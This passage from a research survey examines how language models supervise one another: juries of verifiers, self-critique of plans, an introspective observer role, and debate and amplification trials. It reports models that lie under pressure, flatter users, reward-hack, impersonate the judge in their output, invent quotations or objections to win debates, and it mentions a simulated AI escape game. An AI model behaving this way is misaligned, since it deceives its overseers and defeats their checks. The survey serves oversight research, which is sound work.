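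On the competition problems, the four jurors never all gave the same wrong answer. They all did 3% of the time on GPQA and 14% of the time on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. Some of the shared mistakes on GPQA came from common habits, such as giving a result in the unit that textbooks normally use. When the jury was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems but only 77% on GPQA.

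This favours a supervisor that makes its own forecast before it sees the planner's. If the supervisor only accepts or rejects a claim, it can be wrong in only one way, so $s$ is 1 and a difference between wrong answers can't reveal an error. But making its own forecast helps only if the supervisor's mistakes differ from the planner's, which they don't in the heat pump example.

The answer format also helps reconcile these results with Kohli's disappointing panel. Kohli's judges chose among three labels rather than giving open-ended answers, which left little room for their errors to differ. Kohli also compared the panel with its best member, while Liu mainly compared the jury with a single model's repeated attempts and with trained verifiers. Liu acknowledges that a jury doesn't beat its strongest member when members differ greatly in ability.

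A second model can also help detect errors without giving its own answer or a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability one model assigned to the words of another model's answer. On a test of general knowledge, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model may assign a low probability to a wrong answer that the first model gave confidently, but probably not if both have learned the same false fact.

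These models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and on some trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty worked better. Gorbett and Jana also found that a verifier's surprise was far more informative than its reply when asked directly whether an answer was correct. The verifier's probabilities evidently contained information about errors that its verdicts left out, which is a mild form of withheld knowledge.

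### Language models that check plans

The early experiments on plans used block stacking, a standard test in which a planner rearranges a set of blocks by moving one at a time. Because the rules are completely known, a program that researchers call a sound checker can follow a plan step by step and determine with certainty whether it works.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 propose plans for 100 of these problems and check them itself. If it rejected a plan, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and no checking, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when a sound checker did the checking. When checking its own plans, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid.

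GPT-4 performed much better as a checker in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), approving only 64 of 345 invalid block-stacking plans, or 19%. The plans may have differed in difficulty, but at least part of the gap probably comes from how the 2023 experiment selected its plans. That experiment stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the final invalid plans were mostly ones it had wrongly approved. If a planner proposes only invalid plans and its checker approves each with a probability of 19%, independently of the others, the chance that the checker approves one within 15 attempts is about 95%.

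Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three other tasks. One was block stacking with the same rules but unfamiliar names for the objects and actions. Another was colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. The last was combining four numbers to make 24.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker explains the first error | Sound checker, up to 15 attempts without feedback |
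|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Block stacking with unfamiliar names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |

Self-checking worsened three of the four results, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans that used unfamiliar names, but only 24 of 155 valid plans that used the usual names. Its judgement therefore seems to have depended partly on whether the words were familiar, not only on the rules.

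The last column shows that much of the benefit of a sound checker came from trying again until something worked. The content of the criticism often added little. But a sound checker requires an exact description of what each action does, and nobody can write one for a hospital or an economy. When plans involve systems like these, the supervisor has to supply the missing knowledge of what the actions would do.

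GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rates reveal little about current models. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence about models trained to reason, and their logic puzzles have fixed rules, as block stacking does. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, the strong reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, which suggests that they fail differently from GPT-4. GPT-4 often misapplied simple rules, whereas a reasoning model's answer may contain few mistakes that the model can still recognise.

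### Families, accuracy and shared data

The results on model families seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues recommend a verifier from another family, and Liu's juries also did best with models from different families. But Gorbett and colleagues found almost no reduction in false agreement. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

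In Liu's data, switching from repeated attempts by one model to different models in its family lowers the error correlation by 0.16. Switching to other families lowers it by only another 0.05, so most of the reduction comes from using a different model at all. Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli never paired a model with itself, so they could observe only the smaller effect of switching families.

The studies also differed in what the models judged. Lu and colleagues' verifiers checked answers that a model had just produced, and those answers may contain the same reasoning that misled the verifier. In the other two studies, the models judged claims and sentences from existing data sets. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, so a planner and its supervisor might share more errors than that study's results suggest.

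The formula for false agreement implies that a supervisor's accuracy can matter more than how much its errors differ from the planner's. Choosing a supervisor from a different model family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring both.

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data. Models from the same family are usually trained on similar data, but they also tend to have similar architectures and training methods. Models from different companies have probably learned from many of the same web pages and books, so pairing them still leaves shared data. When accurate models make similar mistakes, the cause could be common data, similar capability or something else.

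Gorbett and colleagues fit the two probes in each pair to separate sets of claims. This lowered the error correlation slightly for one kind of probe and left false agreement unchanged. But they varied only the probes' data, not the underlying models. A direct test would need pairs of models with the same architecture and about the same accuracy, with some pairs trained on the same data and others on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models came closer to this, but their initial training differed in random starting points as well as text.

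## Experiments with supervisors that share the planner's weights

Prompting a model to check its own answers has often helped little, even though the checker shares every weight with the model that wrote them. One possible reason is that developers rarely reward models for accurate statements about themselves, as they do for accurate statements about the world. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a supervisor that shares the network of the model it watches and is trained to make accurate statements about that model.

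### An observer inside the assistant

The researchers started with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model that already worked as an assistant. They added a second role to the network, called the observer, and trained it to answer questions about the assistant in the third person. Here the assistant stands in for the planner and the observer for the supervisor. The observer can draw on everything the network computed while writing the assistant's answer, but the assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or its replies.

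In the first stage of training, the observer learned to imitate about 45,000 example answers. In half of the examples, it saw only a user's request and had to predict something about the assistant's reply, such as the opening words. Another language model had written the correct answer after reading five real replies. In the other half, the researchers had told the assistant to adopt some trait, such as speaking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply without this instruction and answered questions about how the assistant had behaved. Many of these example answers were flawed, and in about 15% of the trait examples the answer quoted words from a different reply.

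The second stage used reinforcement learning and let the observer reason in writing before answering. For some questions, the observer predicted how often the assistant would show a certain behavior after a specific edit to the assistant's prompt. Its reward was $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ was the predicted rate and $y$ the measured rate, so its best strategy was to give its true estimate. For other questions, it picked the correct description of the assistant's next reply. The wrong options described what four other models had written, so knowing what a typical model would do wasn't enough. Throughout both stages, extra training steps pulled the assistant back towards its original behavior.

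In Christiano's set-up, a person judges whether the supervisor's answers are accurate. Here the researchers could check the answers by running the assistant, which removes much of the reward for telling people what they would conclude anyway. They could do this because the questions were about the assistant. A supervisor's forecast about a hospital's reorganisation could not be checked this way, because nobody can run the reorganisation ten times.

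### Five tests

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior that it had not been trained on. It answered without writing out its reasoning first, and they scored the probability it gave to each possible answer.

| Test | What the observer has to recognise | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The assistant changed a moral judgement to match the user's opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 |
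| Lies under pressure | It changed its answer to a science question because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | It is about to cheat on a coding task whose tests no honest solution can pass | 40 | 0.985 |
| False claims | It said that it had run code or that it was human | 400 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | Its numerical estimate would shift if a donation depended on it | 262 | 0.890 |

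The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcripts, reached 0.828, and asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. Fine-tuning the assistant on general examples of honesty raised its score to 0.864, or 0.884 with a prompt that asked for honest answers. The separate role seems to have helped too, since the mean was 0.877 when the researchers gave similar training to the assistant itself and asked about its behavior in a follow-up question.

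The lies under pressure are the closest thing here to withheld knowledge about the world. The assistant reliably gave one answer to a plain chemistry question and a different one when the user said it was for a weapon. The observer did worst on this test, scoring slightly below the best other method, honesty training with the special prompt, which reached 0.835. The test set was small because the researchers found only 73 clear lies among more than 4,000 combinations of question and pressure. The near-perfect score on reward hacking is based on only 20 cheating steps and 20 innocent ones.

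The observer did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its mean AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, and its reasoning grew from about 600 to 1,700 tokens (word fragments), but GLM-5.3 scored 0.822 in the same format. The researchers suspect that much of the drop comes from asking the observer to state a single percentage, which carries less information than its internal probabilities. But people who ask about a complicated plan will probably want a supervisor that can reason, and in that format the observer's advantage over GLM-5.3 had almost disappeared. The researchers scored only fixed-choice answers, so the accuracy of the observer's explanations is unknown.

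Training the observer also changed the assistant. Questioning the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, almost as good as the observer's 0.899 on the same model. The model's ability to report on itself may have spread from the observer role to the assistant role. The researchers think a misaligned assistant might corrupt the observer in the same way. They also recommend against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, because it could learn to evade them. Christiano's planner is rewarded in this way, so the study is evidence that such a supervisor can report on a planner, but it doesn't show whether the reports stay accurate once the planner's reward depends on them.

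### From what a planner does to what a plan causes

The study's main limitation is that all its questions are about the assistant's behavior rather than what would happen in the world if someone followed the assistant's advice.

Questions about behavior can still reveal some knowledge about the world. In the cold room, managers could ask an observer whether the planner would propose the same machine if they wanted to dry plaster. An accurate observer would say no, and the managers would learn that the planner does not expect the machine to warm the room. The observer would truthfully answer yes to the same question about the heat pump in both July and January, so the managers would learn nothing about the summer.

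In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) directly tested forecasts about the world. Three language models proposed 288 changes to programs that learn from data, such as adding a second model and averaging the two. Five models predicted how much each change would alter the program's score, and the researchers then ran the experiments to check the predictions. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had proposed none of the ideas. It correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of them, and its forecasts shared about half of their variance with the results.

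The models that did propose ideas were no more optimistic about their own ideas than the other forecasters were. This is evidence against favoritism, but it is little evidence about shared blind spots. Bansal and colleagues measured favoritism by comparing each model's forecast with those of the other four, which cancels any error that all five make, as subtracting one score from the other did in the example of the thousand plans.

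### Privileged access

The observer may have done well because it shares the assistant's weights, or because it had 45,000 examples of how this assistant behaves. To test which explanation was right, the researchers trained two larger models from other developers on the same examples. Inkling-Small reached a mean AUROC of 0.684 (0.663 in the study's appendix) and Nemotron 3 Super reached 0.647. The researchers took these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider can't get from its behavior.

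The gap probably exaggerates the effect. GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without any training on the examples, so the training evidently did not make the other two good outside monitors. The comparison shows that the observer's data alone are not enough, but a better outside monitor might have come much closer.

Earlier work found clearer signs of privileged access in narrower tasks. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity with activity from another sentence, and trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen3-8B would then say. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54%. On a second task, predicting how removing a hint would change a multiple-choice answer, Qwen3-8B scored 83% and Llama-3.1-8B 58%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on the first task and 9% on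 the second, so the model had the information it needed but could not report it until it was trained to.

In a third task, models described what kind of text activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. An older version, Llama-3-8B, did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64 out of 100, against 76 for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose to 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals, which a closely related model can also have. This complicates oversight, since models with similar internals may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

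*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related advantage for models explaining their own answers. Other models predicted a model's behavior on new questions better from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Access to their own written reasoning may have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, showed the same advantage.

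The effect did not appear in a broader test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused them. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the output of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after they were renamed. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the pair that Li, Guo and colleagues had used, to predict the effects of such edits. Each model was trained on about 24,000 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on as many about the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it.

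Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may first have to learn its general habits, which takes more data when the behaviors are so varied. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found that reinforcement learning improved models' predictions about themselves without consistent signs of privileged access. In an experiment described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models guessed their own randomness settings no more accurately than other models' settings.

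Together, these results give only moderate support to Christiano's hope for a supervisor built on the planner's network. Shared weights can give a supervisor better access to what the planner has computed, but the supervisor doesn't always learn to use it. Its training labels also have to match the planner's current behavior. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's explanations followed its changing behavior when at least 70% of the training labels matched what it currently did. At 60% or below, the explanations' accuracy collapsed. Labels from an early version of a planner could therefore be of little use to a supervisor training alongside a later one.

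### Errors that show only inside the network

Researchers also study withheld knowledge by training a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and testing whether an investigator can recover it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple method that often works. The investigator checks which concepts are active just before the model starts its reply and picks out any that don't appear in the conversation.

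Success with planted secrets may not carry over to a planner's ordinary knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of edits the researchers had made to prompts. They gave it three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted secrets, but it did no better with any of them than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the odd behavior, but one tool's outputs identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. A planted secret stands out because it is unrelated to the conversation, while a planner's reason for choosing a plan may look like an ordinary part of it. The study of the observer didn't include models with planted aims, so nobody knows how well the observer would do on them.

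Verifiers for mathematics provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can check the answers. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a small verifier to choose the best of eight solutions from a language model. It reads the model's activations at the end of each reasoning step, not the text. With about 2 million parameters, it matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million in 15 of 16 comparisons. The activations evidently contain signs of error that are harder to find in the text. But a separate verifier with 7 billion parameters did better on the harder problems. Its size and specialised training probably explain much of this, though some of the mistakes it caught may have left no trace in the model that made them.

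A model can also recognise an error without knowing the right answer. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* reports a test on small Sudoku puzzles in which a probe of the generator's activations separated wrong digits from right ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the generator's own confidence. The researchers then erased exactly the wrong digits in 77 failed puzzles and let the generator try again, but it solved only 6 of them. The rest of its work still supported the original mistake. Similarly, a planner in July might have activations that show something is wrong with the forecast but have no better forecast to offer.

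The checker from the same study helped more by having the generator rewrite whole blocks of text, which raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and coding problems from 35.3% to 43.4%. Like Li and Zhu's checker, it was trained on whether the generator's own final answers were correct. Both methods needed outside knowledge of which answers were right before they could start.

### Training the two jobs together

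Most of these systems add a checker to a finished model, but in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a verifier and a generator of mathematical proofs. They first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They then started the generator from the verifier's weights and used the verifier's scores as its reward. In later rounds, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify proofs.

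The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and made its judgment part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. A supervisor rewarded only for correct verdicts could similarly reject bad plans for reasons unrelated to their actual flaws.

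Although the generator started from a verifier's weights, it at first tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This happened when Shao and colleagues prompted it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply. They then based 24% of its reward on the self-assessment and 76% on the proof, so that reporting an error brought a higher reward than denying it. By the end, the generator usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. With extensive computing time, it scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded those proofs, so the result does not depend on the verifier's grading.

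This is probably the best evidence that one set of weights can learn both to propose and to judge, with each job helping the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* provides further evidence. Models trained only to check their own solutions became about as good at solving mathematics problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. If Christiano's symmetry argument is right, we should expect this kind of overlap between the two skills.

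DeepSeek's method of labelling new proofs could also reinforce a blind spot shared by the verifier and the generator. In the last two rounds, the developers replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the proof was labelled correct if none of these attempts found a genuine flaw. If the verifier always missed an error, the flawed proof would therefore enter its next training set labelled correct, and the generator would earn a full reward for it. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts can check proofs this way because they can follow every step, which they cannot do with the plans that worried Alfour.

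### Inherited dispositions

A supervisor might also take on the planner's preferences. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted entirely of numbers and separators, then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these. Finally, they asked the student questions such as what its favorite animal was.

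When the teacher favored wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But the effect depended heavily on the method. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a correction to them. A medium-sized correction produced the 50.4%, while a very small one produced 1% and a large one produced 22%. The effect disappeared when training could change all of the student's weights. It also mostly disappeared when the test began with different standing instructions from those used in training. But when the instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, wolves appeared in up to 98% of answers.

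Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread, which counts against treating it as a general law about models with a common origin. However, the 2025 experiments found the effect more reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers also use LoRA widely, including for the observer. If a developer made a supervisor by fine-tuning a copy of the planner on the planner's own outputs, the copy might pick up a preference that nobody could find by reading the data. For example, if it picked up a preference for high sensor readings, it might give overly favorable descriptions of plans that raise those readings. This would add to the problem of withheld knowledge, so sharing weights could work against the benefit it is supposed to bring.

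A supervisor built as a head on the planner's own network can inherit the planner's errors without a hidden channel in the data, because it starts with whatever the planner's weights contain, including mistaken beliefs about the world. If those weights encode the false belief that a heat pump always warms, training the head to report accurately on the planner will make it report that belief more faithfully. In Liu's juries, repeated attempts by one model shared more errors than attempts by models from different families, which suggests that a developer would give up some independence by building the supervisor on the planner.

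Developers could use two supervisors to reduce the trade-off between access to the planner's knowledge and independence from it. One would share the planner's weights and report what the planner expects, and the other would have different training data and look for reasons to doubt those expectations. The second would miss some facts that the planner knows, though the first could pass them on. To find out whether this arrangement is worthwhile, researchers would have to measure, on the same planner, how much of its knowledge each supervisor reveals and how often each is wrong about the world when the planner is. The observer's tests cover part of the first measurement, since the assistant's own behavior determines every correct answer.

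## Trials of debate and amplification

Debate is meant to bring out facts that a lone supervisor might omit. Most early trials tested this by giving two debaters a text that the judge couldn't read.

### A story the judge could not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about science-fiction stories. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend one of them for three rounds. The debater wrote 16 versions of every turn, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched it exactly. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate.

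The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer unaided and with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

| Help the judge received | Language model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A language model judge that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time. The comparison with consultancy is the most useful one for withheld knowledge, because a consultant defending the wrong answer had read the passage that refuted it and could leave it out, whereas an opponent in a debate had every reason to quote it. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, debate judges became more accurate and consultancy judges less accurate.

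The quotation tool made the judge's job easier than overseeing a planner would be, because a judge could trust a marked quotation without understanding the rest of the story. A planner might learn from thousands of records that a machine warms only the wall sensor, and it would then have no sentence to quote. An earlier trial with a hidden text, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), cautions that its results don't show that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

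Both debaters read the same story, which contained every fact needed to answer the question. Trials of this kind therefore provide no evidence about shared blind spots.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing both sides and four models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On those sets, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided, though giving the judge the article worked better still.

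Debate's advantage mostly disappeared on five sets of text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself. Much of debate's benefit in the earlier trials may therefore have come from showing the judge hidden text rather than from helping it reason.

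Kenton and colleagues (2024) also examined debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself, while a copy of the same model defended the alternative. The judge caught the first debater's wrong choices far more often than it caught a lone consultant's, but did slightly worse than with a consultant when the choice was right.

This is the closest the 2024 trials came to a shared error, because the second copy would probably have picked the same wrong answer if it had been free to choose. Having to argue the other side sometimes exposed the mistake. But each question had only two options, so the rules assigned the second copy the correct answer. In the July heat pump example, nobody assigns a debater the claim that the heat pump will cool the room.

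In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both sides choose their positions. A proposer solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a proposer defending its own solution without a critic. The table gives the change from this baseline in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

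| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. In the other three pairs, the critic was better, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

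A copy of the proposer can evidently catch some of the proposer's mistakes, since reading a finished solution can expose an error that went unnoticed during writing. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairs of models, though, so they treat it as a hypothesis that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does.

Human judges also have misconceptions. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one, with no text hidden from the judges. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 50% with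 consultancy. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains show that debate can correct a judge who knows less than the debaters, but individual judges still chose the wrong claim about two times in five, not far from guessing. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

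### Debaters trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these trials only prompted models that were already trained. An early exception was *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters against copies of themselves on stories hidden from the judge. Judges became four percentage points more accurate.

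Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed the hidden text. They used reinforcement learning to train a single Gemini model to play both sides of a debate on hard mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice, then argued as Bob that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

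| What set Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weak judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge solved only 66.7% of the problems by itself. Alice lost accuracy by learning from this judge instead of from the correct answers, and adding Bob recovered about 45% of that lost accuracy.

Bob made a larger difference later in training. Without him, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her solutions got worse, as one would expect of a planner trained on a supervisor's stable errors. With Bob present, these comments did not develop and accuracy stayed close to its peak. That stability matters because developers who lack correct answers can't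 tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew very long and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues (2026) discuss, solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

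A critic that objects to everything no longer reveals which solutions it believes are wrong, so debate can lead a model to withhold knowledge as well as reveal it. Persuading the judge can also be difficult, even for an honest debater. When the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob in a separate test, he learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

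Alice and Bob had the same weights, so they may well have shared some mathematical mistakes. These could account for part of the 2.6-point gap between debate and training on the correct answers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish shared mistakes from mistakes that Bob noticed but failed to explain.

### Judges much weaker than the debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in some game is $\Delta$ points below its opponent's, it wins with probability

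$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}}$$

In one study, researchers had many language models play four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a simulated escape attempt by an AI system. In debate, the judge was the overseer. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill at each game to a model's general rating on a public leaderboard. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

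On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The researchers then used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 general points ahead, allowing for intermediate steps in which trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones. The predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game.

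Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the others. The predicted benefit of debate over chance at this gap is therefore less than two percentage points. This doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues' 88%, because their debaters' main advantage was having read a text, and they could share what it said through verified quotations. A gap in general ability is harder to make up for with quotations.

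The predictions also assume that the fitted lines continue and that success at one step doesn't depend on success at the others. The debaters had only been told to compete, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Groups that talk themselves into an error

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure without a judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and vote. The models have no incentive to compete, so the procedure is a poor test of whether competition brings out withheld knowledge. But it does show how discussion affects errors the models share.

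Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), used a mathematical model of debate between models to prove that models with similar abilities or similar answers may settle on the majority's opinion. If that opinion is a misconception the models picked up from shared training data, debate will tend to entrench it. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) attributes this to each model starting with a bias towards the misconception and its peers' answers then pushing it further towards it.

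A small invented example shows why the second step is a mistake. Three copies of a model each give a false answer a 60% chance of being right, so all three choose it. One copy reads the other two answers and treats them as independent witnesses who are right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds it gives to the false answer become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 8.2$$

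which is a probability of 89%. But copies with the same training were bound to agree, so their agreement is no evidence at all and the copy should have stayed at 60%.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a small model discussed hard mathematics or general knowledge questions for three rounds. For all three models tested, the group was no more accurate than ten copies that each revised their answers alone, although discussion used two to three times as much text. Copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. The final vote also rejected many correct answers that at least one copy had found, which lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

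Debate can make shared errors more common even when it improves accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three agents that debated with three that revised separately. Debate improved on the agents' first majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after revising separately. Managers who treated a unanimous forecast as especially reliable would be worse off after such a debate. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that agreement on a wrong answer can arise suddenly, once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold.

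One remedy is to mix different models, as *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends after comparing five debate methods on nine benchmarks. A mixed team may do better because its members make different mistakes, or just because one of them is stronger.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests that stronger models are better at correcting a wrong majority. In logic problems where most of a mixed team began with a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash overcame the false consensus in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did so in only 3.6%. Diversity alone did little to help the weaker model, which went along with the group. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion among models of different ability can lower accuracy, even when the stronger ones are in the majority. The models often gave up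 correct answers to agree with the others.

Diversity may still help somewhat. Carro and colleagues also had panels of language models deliberate about the debates they had read. In panels of identical judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In mixed panels, they abandoned wrong answers more often. None of the panels became significantly more accurate as a group, though. To credit diversity with a gain, researchers would have to show that a mixed team beats a team made up entirely of copies of its best member, and Kohli's panel of judges suggests that this is hard to do.

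### Amplification on problems with known answers

Amplification has been tested much less than debate. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested it on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule that maps each of 64 numbers to another, and had to find the result of applying the rule to a number up to 64 times. In another, it had to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.

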